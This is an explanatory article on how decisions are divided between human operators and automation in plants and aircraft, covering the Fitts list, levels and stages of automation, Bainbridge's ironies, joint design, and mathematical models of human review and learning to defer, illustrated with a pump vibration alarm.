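# Dividing decisions between people and algorithms in engineering and operations

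## What it means to divide a decision between a person and a machine

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide which functions a person will perform and which a machine will. It arises wherever people use computers to help run complicated equipment, as in power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and air traffic control. It belongs to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to what people can and cannot do. A review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), starts from two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Engineers can seldom answer yes to both, so people and machines share most tasks.

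Some of those shared tasks are decisions, and it is harder to see where a decision divides than where a physical job does. Suppose a pump moves hot solvent between two vessels in a chemical plant. A sensor on the bearing housing measures the pump's vibration, and an alarm sounds in the control room when the vibration passes a set value. The pump may then have to shut down. Stopping a healthy pump interrupts production and can upset the equipment downstream, but running a failing one can wreck the bearing, break the seal and let the solvent out.

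A decision about the pump has several parts, which can be divided between people and machines. A fixed sensor can gather the data, or a technician can walk round with a handheld meter. Someone or something must then interpret the data, because a worn bearing, a loose mounting and vapour bubbles in the liquid all make a pump shake but call for different responses. The next step is to choose between stopping the pump, slowing it down, switching to the spare and running on until the batch is finished. An operator can carry out that choice by pressing a button, or a control system can cut power to the motor. Someone may also be able to stop the shutdown once it has begun.

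The managers of two plants can both truthfully report that the operator decides, even if the answers to nearly all of these questions differ between the plants. At one plant, the operator studies the raw vibration trace and works out what to do. At the other, software prepares a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the operator clicks "accept". Engineers have built several classifications to distinguish such cases.

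### The Fitts list

Fitts (1951) drew up the best known of these lists with nine other psychologists in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, written for the American board that was planning the future control of air traffic. The list compares people with what the group called "present-day machines" and gives six abilities in which people appeared to be superior and five in which machines did.

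The human column lists detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing relevant facts for a long time and recalling them when needed, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Fitts and his colleagues supported these entries with everyday examples. The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. Drivers recognise their own cars from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust. An experienced traffic controller facing a new kind of emergency can still draw on similar cases, including some he has only heard about.

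The machine column contains responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. As evidence on speed, the group cited experiments in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented. After the blindfold came off, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft from their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. Brief storage is in the column because it is hard to be sure that a person has noticed and kept a particular fact, which is why controllers often ask pilots to confirm that they have understood an instruction.

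For the pump, the machine column covers sampling the sensor many times a second and comparing every reading with a limit, for two hundred pumps at once. The human column covers an operator's memory that this pump shook the same way after its last overhaul and settled within the hour, or a suspicion that the trouble began when the supplier changed the grade of solvent.

Some entries in the Fitts list are now outdated, as Fitts's group expected when it warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, notes complaints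 that the list is outdated and too simple but still treats it as a useful starting point.

The list classifies abilities, so an engineer who reads that people have better judgement still does not know whether the operator should approve the shutdown beforehand, have a minute to cancel it, or hear about it afterwards.

### Ten levels of authority

Designers long treated each task as one for either the human or the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Scales of automation describe the arrangements in between. A level of automation is the amount of authority the machine has. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface can control underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) tabulates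 the ten levels in the form that later researchers used. Applied to the pump, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator notices the shaking, works out the cause and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists "run on", "slow down", "switch to spare" and "stop" |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen shows only "switch to spare" and "stop" |
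| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "stop"; the operator has to go and do it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the control system stops the pump |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A 60-second countdown runs and the pump stops unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump stops and a message appears |
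| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pump stops; the operator has to query the system to find out why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The pump stops; a message appears only if the software rates the event as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump stops and no command from the operator can prevent it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing, so it matters more than its place in the middle of the table suggests. If the operator is on the telephone when the recommendation appears, the pump keeps running at level 5 but stops a minute later at level 6. Which is safer depends on what the pump is used for, which the level number doesn't indicate. Stopping is probably the cautious course with hot solvent, but if the same pump were supplying cooling water to a reactor vessel, an unattended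 shutdown could be dangerous.

The scale also does not fix how long the veto at level 6 lasts. Sixty seconds is long enough to check the trend over the past hour but too short to send somebody out to listen to the bearing. A design with a two-second countdown is formally at level 6, but the operator has about as much say as at level 7. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, but this matters because an operator who does not know that the pump has stopped may keep filling the vessel it was emptying.

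### Four stages

Cummings observes that a scale of this kind mainly describes who has authority over the final choice. An operator who clicks "accept" under a ready-made diagnosis and one who does so after examining the trace are both at level 5. To tell them apart, a designer has to look at what happened before the choice.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the missing dimension. They divided the work into four stages, and a machine can take on any of them to a greater or lesser extent:

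- **Information acquisition** is the gathering and filtering of data. At the pump, sensors record vibration and bearing temperature, and software discards readings from a faulty sensor.
- **Information analysis** turns the data into an assessment. Software compares the pattern of vibration with known faults and reports a worn bearing.
- **Decision and action selection** is the choice of what to do, here between running on, slowing down, switching to the spare and stopping.
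- **Action implementation** is the carrying out. The control system cuts the power, closes the valves and starts the spare.

These four stages correspond to the first four questions about the pump. The fifth question, who can stop the shutdown, concerns authority and so belongs to the levels. Each stage has its own level, so a full description of a design is a profile of four settings that can vary almost independently. Software may diagnose the bearing without help and leave the response entirely to the operator. In other cases, a technician with a handheld meter concludes that the bearing is failing and types in that finding, and the control system selects and runs a fixed shutdown sequence.

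Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that choosing well matters because automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. For example, an operator who no longer reads the vibration trace now has to judge whether to trust the diagnosis.

### Degree of automation

Researchers studying how automation affects performance need a way to tell which of two designs is more automated. The usual measure is the degree of automation, an ordering that combines levels and stages. All else equal, a design ranks higher if its level of automation is higher, if it automates a later stage, or both.

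These rules do not rank some pairs of designs. Four numbers, one per stage, can represent each pump system: 0 means manual work, 1 means a low level of automation and 2 means a high level.

System A, at (2, 2, 0, 0), collects the data and delivers a finished diagnosis but gives no help with the response. System B, at (2, 1, 1, 0), collects the data, highlights unusual readings without naming a fault, and lists the possible actions. Neither has the higher degree of automation, because System A does more of the analysis and System B reaches a later stage. System C, at (2, 2, 1, 0), delivers the diagnosis and also lists the actions. It ranks above both, because it covers one more stage than System A and does more of the analysis than System B.

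Adding up the numbers does not resolve the tie between A and B. Both systems total 4. If the designer writes 3 for a high level instead of 2, System A scores higher, by 6 to 5. If the designer keeps the original numbers but counts the choice of action double, reasoning that choosing matters more than analysing, System B scores higher, by 5 to 4. The numbers give only the order of levels within each stage, and no one has established how to weigh analysis against choosing. A claim that "more automation" had some effect, such as those tested in simulator studies, therefore makes sense only for designs that the rules can rank.

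### What is left for the person

These designs give the operator different jobs. Fitts and his colleagues outlined four possible futures for air traffic control: a fully automatic system, an automatic system with human monitors, a semi-automatic system in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with much better displays and computers. Later systems have required finer distinctions, and four roles come up repeatedly.

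When the operator must approve each action, as at level 5, nothing happens to the pump until they agree. They have a real choice only if they have time to examine the case and information besides the recommendation. Requiring approval also delays the action, so if a bearing can seize within seconds, the pump will sometimes fail while the operator is still reading.

Under **monitoring with a veto**, the system acts unless the operator objects. This suits a plant with hundreds of pumps because the operator attends only to the doubtful cases, but somebody has to notice which cases are doubtful. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that people in jobs with long inactive stretches become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They suggested that machines should generally monitor people instead.

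**Taking over on request.** The machine runs the process by itself and hands control to the operator when it meets conditions it cannot manage. A pump controller might adjust speed for weeks, then switch to manual and sound an alarm when two sensors contradict each other. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach to industrial automation. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) found that automation was creating more and more jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. The operator must also act when the automation itself fails. For instance, if a tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, the reactor will probably shut down automatically, but if it doesn't, the operator shuts it down.

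**Setting limits in advance.** An engineer specifies that a pump will stop by itself whenever vibration exceeds, say, 11 millimetres per second for three seconds. When this happens, nobody in the control room makes the decision. The engineer made it when setting the limit, perhaps two years earlier, without knowing what else would be going wrong in the plant when the pump stopped. The quality of the decision depends on how well the engineer foresaw the circumstances and whether anyone has revised the limit since.

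One pump can involve several of these roles. Between 7 and 11 millimetres per second the system may need approval to act, and above 11 it may act alone within the engineer's limit. The division can also change during a shift. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* covers designs in which tasks move between person and machine as the workload changes. For example, a control system might take over minor shutdowns while the operator deals with forty alarms, then return them afterwards. In some new reactors, part of the work goes to neither person nor machine, because cooling water circulates over the fuel by natural convection and the operator only has to watch it.

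### Terms for judging a division

Two terms describe how well such arrangements work. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated cue more weight than the other evidence warrants, as when an operator accepts a diagnosis of "worn bearing" although the pump's temperature and sound both point to a loose mounting.

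Augmentation means that a person with the algorithm performs better than the person alone. Synergy is stricter and requires the two together to perform better than either one alone. Suppose an operator alone judges 80 of 100 alarms correctly, the software alone judges 90 correctly, and the two together judge 86 correctly. This is augmentation without synergy, and if only accuracy mattered, the plant would do better to let the software judge the alarms alone.

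Different kinds of evidence help show whether a real division meets either standard. Engineering arguments set out what a division ought to achieve. A mathematical model can show the conditions under which a person could improve on an algorithm, such as how often the operator would have to be right when the algorithm's diagnosis is wrong. Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to work with or without advice and so test whether the advice changes their choices, though the stakes are seldom as high as they are in a real plant. Pooling many such experiments gives an average effect and some indication of which tasks favour combining a person with an algorithm.

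In simulators, researchers can stage failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for and compare how operators cope at different degrees of automation. Studies of design teams and operations planners, and records from software companies, are closer to ordinary work, but they often lack a comparison group, so researchers can't separate the effect of the algorithm from everything else that changed. In accident reports, investigators reconstruct step by step how a division of decisions failed, but the reports can't be used to calculate how often this happens because they leave out cases where the operator caught the fault. Standards and laws specify who must have final authority, but they don't establish whether that person has the time and information to use it.

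## How engineers have argued the division should be made

Levels and stages can be used to describe a division of work, but not to choose one. Engineers have defended four principles for choosing: give each function to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better; automate everything possible and leave people the rest; design person and machine as one system; or let the division change while the plant is running. Much of their disagreement is about whether a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest of it.

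### Giving each function to the better performer

If software recognises worn bearings more accurately than operators do, and operators choose better responses in unusual circumstances, it seems obvious to give the diagnosis to the software and the choice of response to the operator. Comparing capabilities this way also lets a designer record why each function was assigned to a person or to software, so a reviewer can dispute the assignments one at a time. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most allocation methods still compare capabilities first, then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety.

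Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the whole approach. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They disputed the idea of substitution, which assumes that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave everything else unchanged. They argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An operator who reads the pump's vibration trace every hour also learns what a healthy trace looks like for that pump. When software takes over the diagnosis, the operator stops learning this. The operator was given the choice of response because of good judgement, which came partly from reading the trace.

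Substitution can work, but Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, limit it to parts that do not interact and do not wear appreciably. An operator and a diagnostic program interact constantly, since the output of each is the input of the other. Hollnagel and Dekker also trace the lists to a view of people as fallible machines. This is a little unfair to Fitts's list, which includes more advantages for people than for machines, but their point about interaction does not depend on that claim.

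Some practitioners had already lost patience with formal allocation. *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996) recalls that Robert Fuld, drawing on his own design work, had called it problematic and frustrating while major textbooks still promoted it. The article's main concern was that nobody in the field had answered him.

The usual defence of function allocation is that somebody has to divide the work anyway. *Function Allocation* (2025), from a conference on nuclear plant control, starts from that point and looks for techniques that give designers more than descriptions of roles. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together", which is a good question, but the team specifying the control system must still decide whether the software or the operator issues the stop command. The substitution critique shows that comparing abilities is not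 enough, but designers still need the comparison, because coordination won't help if the operator or the software cannot do the job at all.

### Automating everything possible

Machines do not get tired, and people cannot make errors in a function that a machine performs reliably. Automation also reduces the number of staff needed. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, give the example of airliners, whose flight crews shrank from three or more to two. Even Bainbridge, the best-known critic of this principle, accepted that a failure developing within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

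*Ironies of Automation* argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. They usually include watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

The operator then loses practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. After taking over, the expert may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people easily recall only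 what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

The operator also lacks current knowledge. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had predictions about what it would do next and plans for responding. Someone who takes over in a hurry has no such predictions or plans.

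People are poorly suited to monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can signal a fault instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so.

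Designers install a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does, using more variables and working faster. An operator asked to check the computer therefore cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers distrusted human judgement enough to replace it, it is unclear why that judgement should win when the operator and the computer disagree.

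This matters most when the operator has to take over from the automation, usually because something has gone wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but has had little practice and may have a lot to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

If designers automate all they can, the tasks left to people are, by definition, the ones they couldn't automate. Those tasks need not be the hardest, though, since some stay manual only because automating them would cost more than the product justifies. The claim that a person cannot check the computer is true only in the sense that an operator cannot repeat its calculation in real time. The operator may still be able to test the result against information the computer lacks, such as the sound of a bearing.

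The other steps are empirical predictions:

- Operators who only monitor lose manual and diagnostic skill.
- People who have not been controlling a process make worse decisions when they first take over.
- Attention to a quiet display fails within about half an hour, in a control room as well as in a laboratory.
- Operators check automation less after it has worked well for a long time.

Any of these effects could be absent from a particular plant, or too small to matter. Bainbridge cited studies for some of them but reported no measurements of her own. Researchers have since tested several, including skill loss, in simulators.

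Defenders of extensive automation can accept the predictions but argue that the remedies are known. Bainbridge suggested hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also warned that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on their own initiative during night shifts unless managers were present.

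Where possible, it is better to design the system so that nobody has to take over. If stopping the pump is simple and cheap, an automatic shutdown avoids giving an operator an impossible job. Bainbridge's argument applies fully to processes that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and to any design that still relies on a person to step in when the automation fails.

### Designing person and machine as one system

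If the operator's work changes whenever the machine's does, it makes sense to design the two together. Hollnagel and Dekker favour treating them as a "joint cognitive system", a single unit that pursues goals and adapts its plans. Their example is a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams using new monitoring equipment during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to reconfigure the display before every operation. Technicians connected the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it each time. A table showing who monitored which variable would not have included this work.

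*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives robot designers a more exact way to look for such work. It defines capacity as everything a person or machine needs to perform an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A person or machine that lacks part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies in a joint activity.

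A dependency is "hard" if the activity cannot go ahead unless somebody meets it, and "soft" if meeting it only creates a chance to do better. An operator in a distant control room has a hard dependency on the sensor, because without it they would know nothing about the vibration. The diagnostic software has a soft dependency on the operator. It can produce a diagnosis without the information that the supplier has changed the solvent, but the diagnosis may improve if the operator can enter it. A designer who only assigns tasks has no reason to provide a place to enter that information.

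Meeting one dependency can create another. A guide dog can help a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues ask designers to trace these chains and to make each partner observable, predictable and directable, which means roughly that the other can see, anticipate and influence what it does. They illustrated the method with their results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition in which 26 teams attempted three tasks. Competing teams differ in programmers and software as well as design philosophy, so a ranking cannot isolate the effect of the method.

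An engineer might object that these chains have no natural end and that "design the whole system" is hard to put into a specification. Johnson and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier theories of teamwork. Feigh and Pritchett come closer to a checklist, with five requirements that any workable allocation should meet. These can be used to check an allocation in which software collects the pump data and identifies the fault, an operator chooses the response, and the control system carries it out.

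A person or algorithm must be able to perform every function assigned to it. Monitoring software, for example, may be able to detect worn bearings but not vapour bubbles after a change of solvent. Feigh and Pritchett warn that designers often assess machines only under expected conditions, a lower standard than they apply to people.

Each person or algorithm must also be able to handle all its functions at once. Suppose a dip in the electricity supply sets off alarms on ten pumps. If each alarm takes the operator two minutes to assess and a damaged bearing fails after ten minutes, the operator can assess only five of the ten pumps in time. The average workload over the shift would still look very low, which is why Feigh and Pritchett want designers to examine peaks in workload.

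**The split must require only a reasonable amount of coordination.** Every division adds coordination work to the original task. Here the operator has to read and question the diagnosis, tell the control system that a technician is beside the pump, and prevent a restart until the technician is clear. The two-minute estimate may have left out the time this takes, so the designer has to recheck the operator's total load.

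**The split must suit how the process behaves.** In an aircraft, a pilot may control pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so the pilot has to correct for what the throttle does. Something similar could happen at the pump if the operator slows it down to reduce the vibration and a separate flow controller detects the drop in flow and speeds it up again.

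**Designers must choose the split deliberately**, and they should do so before they build the technology and interfaces. If the plant has already bought diagnostic software that displays only a verdict, showing the operator the trace may be expensive, and managers will probably write a procedure instead. *Function allocation in complex systems* extends responsibility for these choices beyond designers to the people who commission, sponsor, implement and use a system.

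The proposed split fails the second and fourth tests. An engineer could repair it by letting the system stop the worst pumps automatically and by suspending the flow controller whenever the operator sets the speed. Both repairs add coordination work, because the operator must find out which pumps have stopped and remember to restore flow control.

Feigh and Pritchett also separate authority from responsibility. If the system makes stops alone but the plant holds the operator responsible for them, the operator still has to monitor them. They treat this mismatch as a source of extra work that designers should look for.

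### High automation with high human control

On the ten-level scale, a machine gains authority only as a person loses it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected that trade-off and put automation and human control on separate axes. He argued that people designing systems for complex, poorly understood tasks should usually aim for a high level of both.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and no control for the patient. A more automated device could use body sensors to vary the dose, but it would not measure the patient's pain or give them any control. Letting the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose gives them control with little automation, although the device needs an interlock that typically blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes. Shneiderman's preferred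 design keeps the trigger and uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also explains the limits to the patient, while a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices.

Shneiderman made exceptions for airbags, pacemakers and other devices that must act before anyone could intervene, and for activities such as playing the piano, where people want to do the work themselves. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses his axes to criticise trading algorithms that run without oversight, because they could destabilise a market before traders had time to stop them, even if the traders had the formal right to do so.

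The morphine example works because the patient and the machine control different things. The patient says when relief is needed, while the machine sets the dose and can refuse one. But an operator and a control system cannot both have the last word on whether a particular pump stops now. Shneiderman's claim is therefore convincing for a whole system, where people can control some functions while machines perform others, but it does not remove the conflict over a single decision. He also acknowledged that the field lacked objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, engineers who disagree about whether a design gives people "high control" have no test to settle it. He left open how to preserve people's skill and vigilance when they act less often, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

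Shneiderman objected to calling computers "teammates" and cited Johnson and colleagues as an example. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that the dispute continues and takes a middle position, accepting collaboration provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. The two sides give designers more similar advice than their vocabulary suggests. Shneiderman wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, while Johnson and colleagues want them to be observable, predictable and directable. These lists are nearly the same, and one well-designed pump display could satisfy both.

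### Changing the division during operation

Any fixed split is a compromise between quiet and busy periods. Moving tasks to the machine at busy times and back afterwards could relieve operators while still giving them some regular practice. Bainbridge described an early version of this approach by Chu and Rouse. The computer took over decision-making once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

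The operator has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or the two will be like a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible. People also need time to move from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. Bainbridge quoted Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A system that automatically takes over tasks at busy times would then do so when people are least willing to let it.

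Johnson and colleagues, who had worked extensively on such systems, wrote that the main challenge is deciding what to adjust and when, because it is hard to predict how a change will affect everything else. Designers can reduce this difficulty by defining a few arrangements in advance and letting the person select one, much as airline pilots select autopilot modes. But selecting an arrangement adds a task when the operator has the least time to spare. Only experiments, many of them in simulators, can show whether the reduced workload is worth the interruption.

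### What argument can settle and what needs measurement

Conceptual analysis can find faults in a design before anyone builds or tests it. For example, an operator who has thirty seconds to approve a shutdown but needs two minutes to read the evidence cannot give informed approval. Analysis can also find coordination work that nobody has assigned, or a person who is responsible for an action they cannot influence.

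These arguments cannot supply the quantities that most practical choices depend on. A plant manager cannot learn from Bainbridge's reasoning whether operators need practice every week or every year. Dekker and Woods's claim that automation transforms work is consistent with the work getting better or worse, and it is hard to refute until someone specifies the change they expect. A designer who accepts every argument for joint design still has to find out whether an operator's corrections are worth the time they take.

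Feigh and Pritchett acknowledge that many important features of an allocation appear only in simulation or in actual operation. Their companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, addresses this with a computer model. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on work between 2006 and 2010, describes using such a model to simulate an airliner's arrival and approach under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual. The researchers tested each division in four scenarios (including a late descent and an unexpected tailwind), with three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, making 144 combinations. They counted the pilot's tasks, the interruptions from the automation and the extra monitoring that arose when the pilot was responsible for something the automation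 controlled. These counts can measure how much monitoring a division requires, but not whether a real pilot would keep it up, because the pilot was also simulated.

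## Mathematical models of when a person improves on an algorithm

Whether human monitoring improves an algorithm's decisions depends on how often the person corrects a wrong answer and how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one. Simple algebra relates these two rates to the accuracy of the person and algorithm together. An engineer who measures only the amount of monitoring can't tell whether it improves decisions. More elaborate models add costs, queues and fatigue.

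### The condition for review to raise accuracy

Suppose an algorithm is right in a share a of cases and a person reviews every answer. The person turns a share c of the wrong answers into right ones, but also replaces a share f of the right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy after review is

a + c(1 − a) − fa

so review raises accuracy only if c(1 − a) is greater than fa.

For example, diagnostic software with a = 0.90 would diagnose 900 of 1,000 pump alarms correctly and 100 incorrectly. An operator with c = 0.40 would correct 40 of the errors. With f = 0.05, the operator would also override 5% of the 900 correct diagnoses, adding 45 errors. The plant would end up with 895 correct diagnoses, five fewer than with the software alone.

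Rearranging the condition gives c/f > a/(1 − a). At 90% accuracy, c/f must exceed 9, and this operator's ratio is 8. At 99% accuracy, it must exceed 99. An operator who corrected 40% of the errors would then have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 correct answers, and even one who corrected every error could spoil no more than about one in 100.

A correction raises the score only if the new answer is right. For example, the software may report a worn bearing and the operator may change this to a loose mounting, when the real cause is vapour bubbles. The operator was right to be suspicious, but the score stays the same because both answers are wrong.

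### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let B be the cost that a correction avoids, D the cost of a wrong override and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile if

c(1 − a)B > faD + k

Suppose that missing a bearing failure costs £20,000 and an unnecessary shutdown costs £2,000. If the operator's 40 corrections all catch failures that the software missed, and the 45 new errors are all unnecessary shutdowns, review saves £800,000 and costs £90,000 plus the operator's time. If the corrections instead prevent unnecessary shutdowns and the new errors cancel necessary shutdowns, review saves £80,000 and costs £900,000 plus the operator's time. Accuracy is 89.5% in both cases. Managers who record only how often operators override the software cannot tell which case applies to their plant.

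Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the product of three quantities: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Human review lowers the second quantity by stopping some wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. Automation is at its best level when a small increase would save as much in running costs as it would add in expected loss. This level falls as failures become more likely or more severe.

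Srivastava and Sah usefully separate the quality of a model from the quality of the controls around it, but they leave out the harm an operator can do by overriding a correct output. They assume that harm occurs only when the system fails, so more oversight always looks safer and its only drawback is its price. They have not tested their model on operating data.

### Sending only some cases to the person

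The review condition applies to whichever cases the person reviews, so a person who lowers accuracy overall may still raise it on a well-chosen subset. Suppose the 90% comes from a mixture of easy and hard cases:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Machine right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 85% |
| Hard | 20% | 58% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 83% |

If the operator in the earlier example has the same c and f on both groups, reviewing the 800 easy alarms loses about 33 correct diagnoses and reviewing the 200 hard ones gains about 28. Reviewing both groups therefore loses about five correct diagnoses overall, while reviewing only the hard alarms keeps the gain of about 28.

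Deferral gives the person the whole decision on some cases. The rule is to defer a case when the person's expected loss on it is lower than the machine's. If all errors are equally serious, this means sending each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Here the machine keeps the easy cases and the person takes the hard ones, for an accuracy of 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 75% = 93.4%. This is synergy because it is higher than both the machine's 90% and the person's 83%, even though the person is less accurate overall.

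If people have time for only half the hard cases, the machine decides the rest and the score falls to 91.7%, which is still higher than the machine scores alone.

The calculation assumes there is a way to tell hard cases from easy ones before the answer is known. Each hard case sent to the person adds 0.17 correct decisions on average, and each easy case sent by mistake loses 0.13. Deferral therefore helps only if more than about 43% of the deferred cases are hard, compared with the 20% that random selection would give.

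### How software learns when to defer

An older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty per case. The model then hands over cases that are difficult for it, even if they are more difficult for the person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of software that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Passing these to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor is better at recognising them.

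They proposed "learning to defer", which replaces the fixed price with the person's actual loss. For each case i in the training data, let s be 1 if the software defers and 0 if it answers. Training looks for the model and the deferral rule that together minimise

Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) × machine's lossᵢ + sᵢ × person's lossᵢ + γsᵢ ]

where γ is an optional charge for taking up the person's time. If the person's loss were the same on every case, this would reduce to rejection learning. The training data must include the person's past decisions as well as the correct answers. Madras and colleagues treated the person as a fixed "black box" whose behaviour the software can predict but not change, and they tested the method on simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent.

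If the loss is a simple count of errors, the best possible rule is the one in the worked example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They also addressed the difficulty of training a neural network with this loss. An error count changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it, and they needed a smooth substitute with the same best solution.

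Their substitute adds one output, "defer", to the network's list of possible answers. On every case, training rewards the network for the probability it gives to the correct answer and, if the person got that case right, for the probability it gives to "defer". Let p be the chance that the machine's best answer is right and q the chance that the person is. After ideal training, the network gives its best answer a probability of p/(1 + q) and "defer" a probability of q/(1 + q), so comparing the two outputs is the same as comparing p with q. The outputs would be 0.33 and 0.43 on a hard case from the table, so the network would defer, and 0.53 and 0.46 on an easy one, so it would answer.

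A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. This also leads to the right rule if there is enough data and the classifier can learn any pattern. When data or the classifier is limited, training the two together lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the person is weak. Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on small photographs, with a simulated person whose answers they drew from those of real annotators. The simulated person alone was right about 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% for joint training and 95.1% for the separate method. The jointly trained network classified about half the images itself and was right on 99.2% of them.

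The mathematical guarantee covers only an ideal search over every possible function, and a real network can represent only some of them. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that, with such a limited set, the 2020 substitute can miss an error-free split even when one is available. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a replacement that finds such splits.

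*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's consultation fee to that expert's expected loss, and the best rule picks the lowest total. If the fee for asking the operator is equivalent to 0.05 errors, the hard cases are still worth sending, because sending each one prevents 0.17 errors on average. If the fee is equivalent to 0.2 errors, they are not worth sending.

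### Combining two judgements on the same case

Deferral uses only one judgement per case. If the person and the machine both judge every case, a statistical rule can choose between their answers according to how confident each is. This takes more of the person's time, but it can use information that neither has alone.

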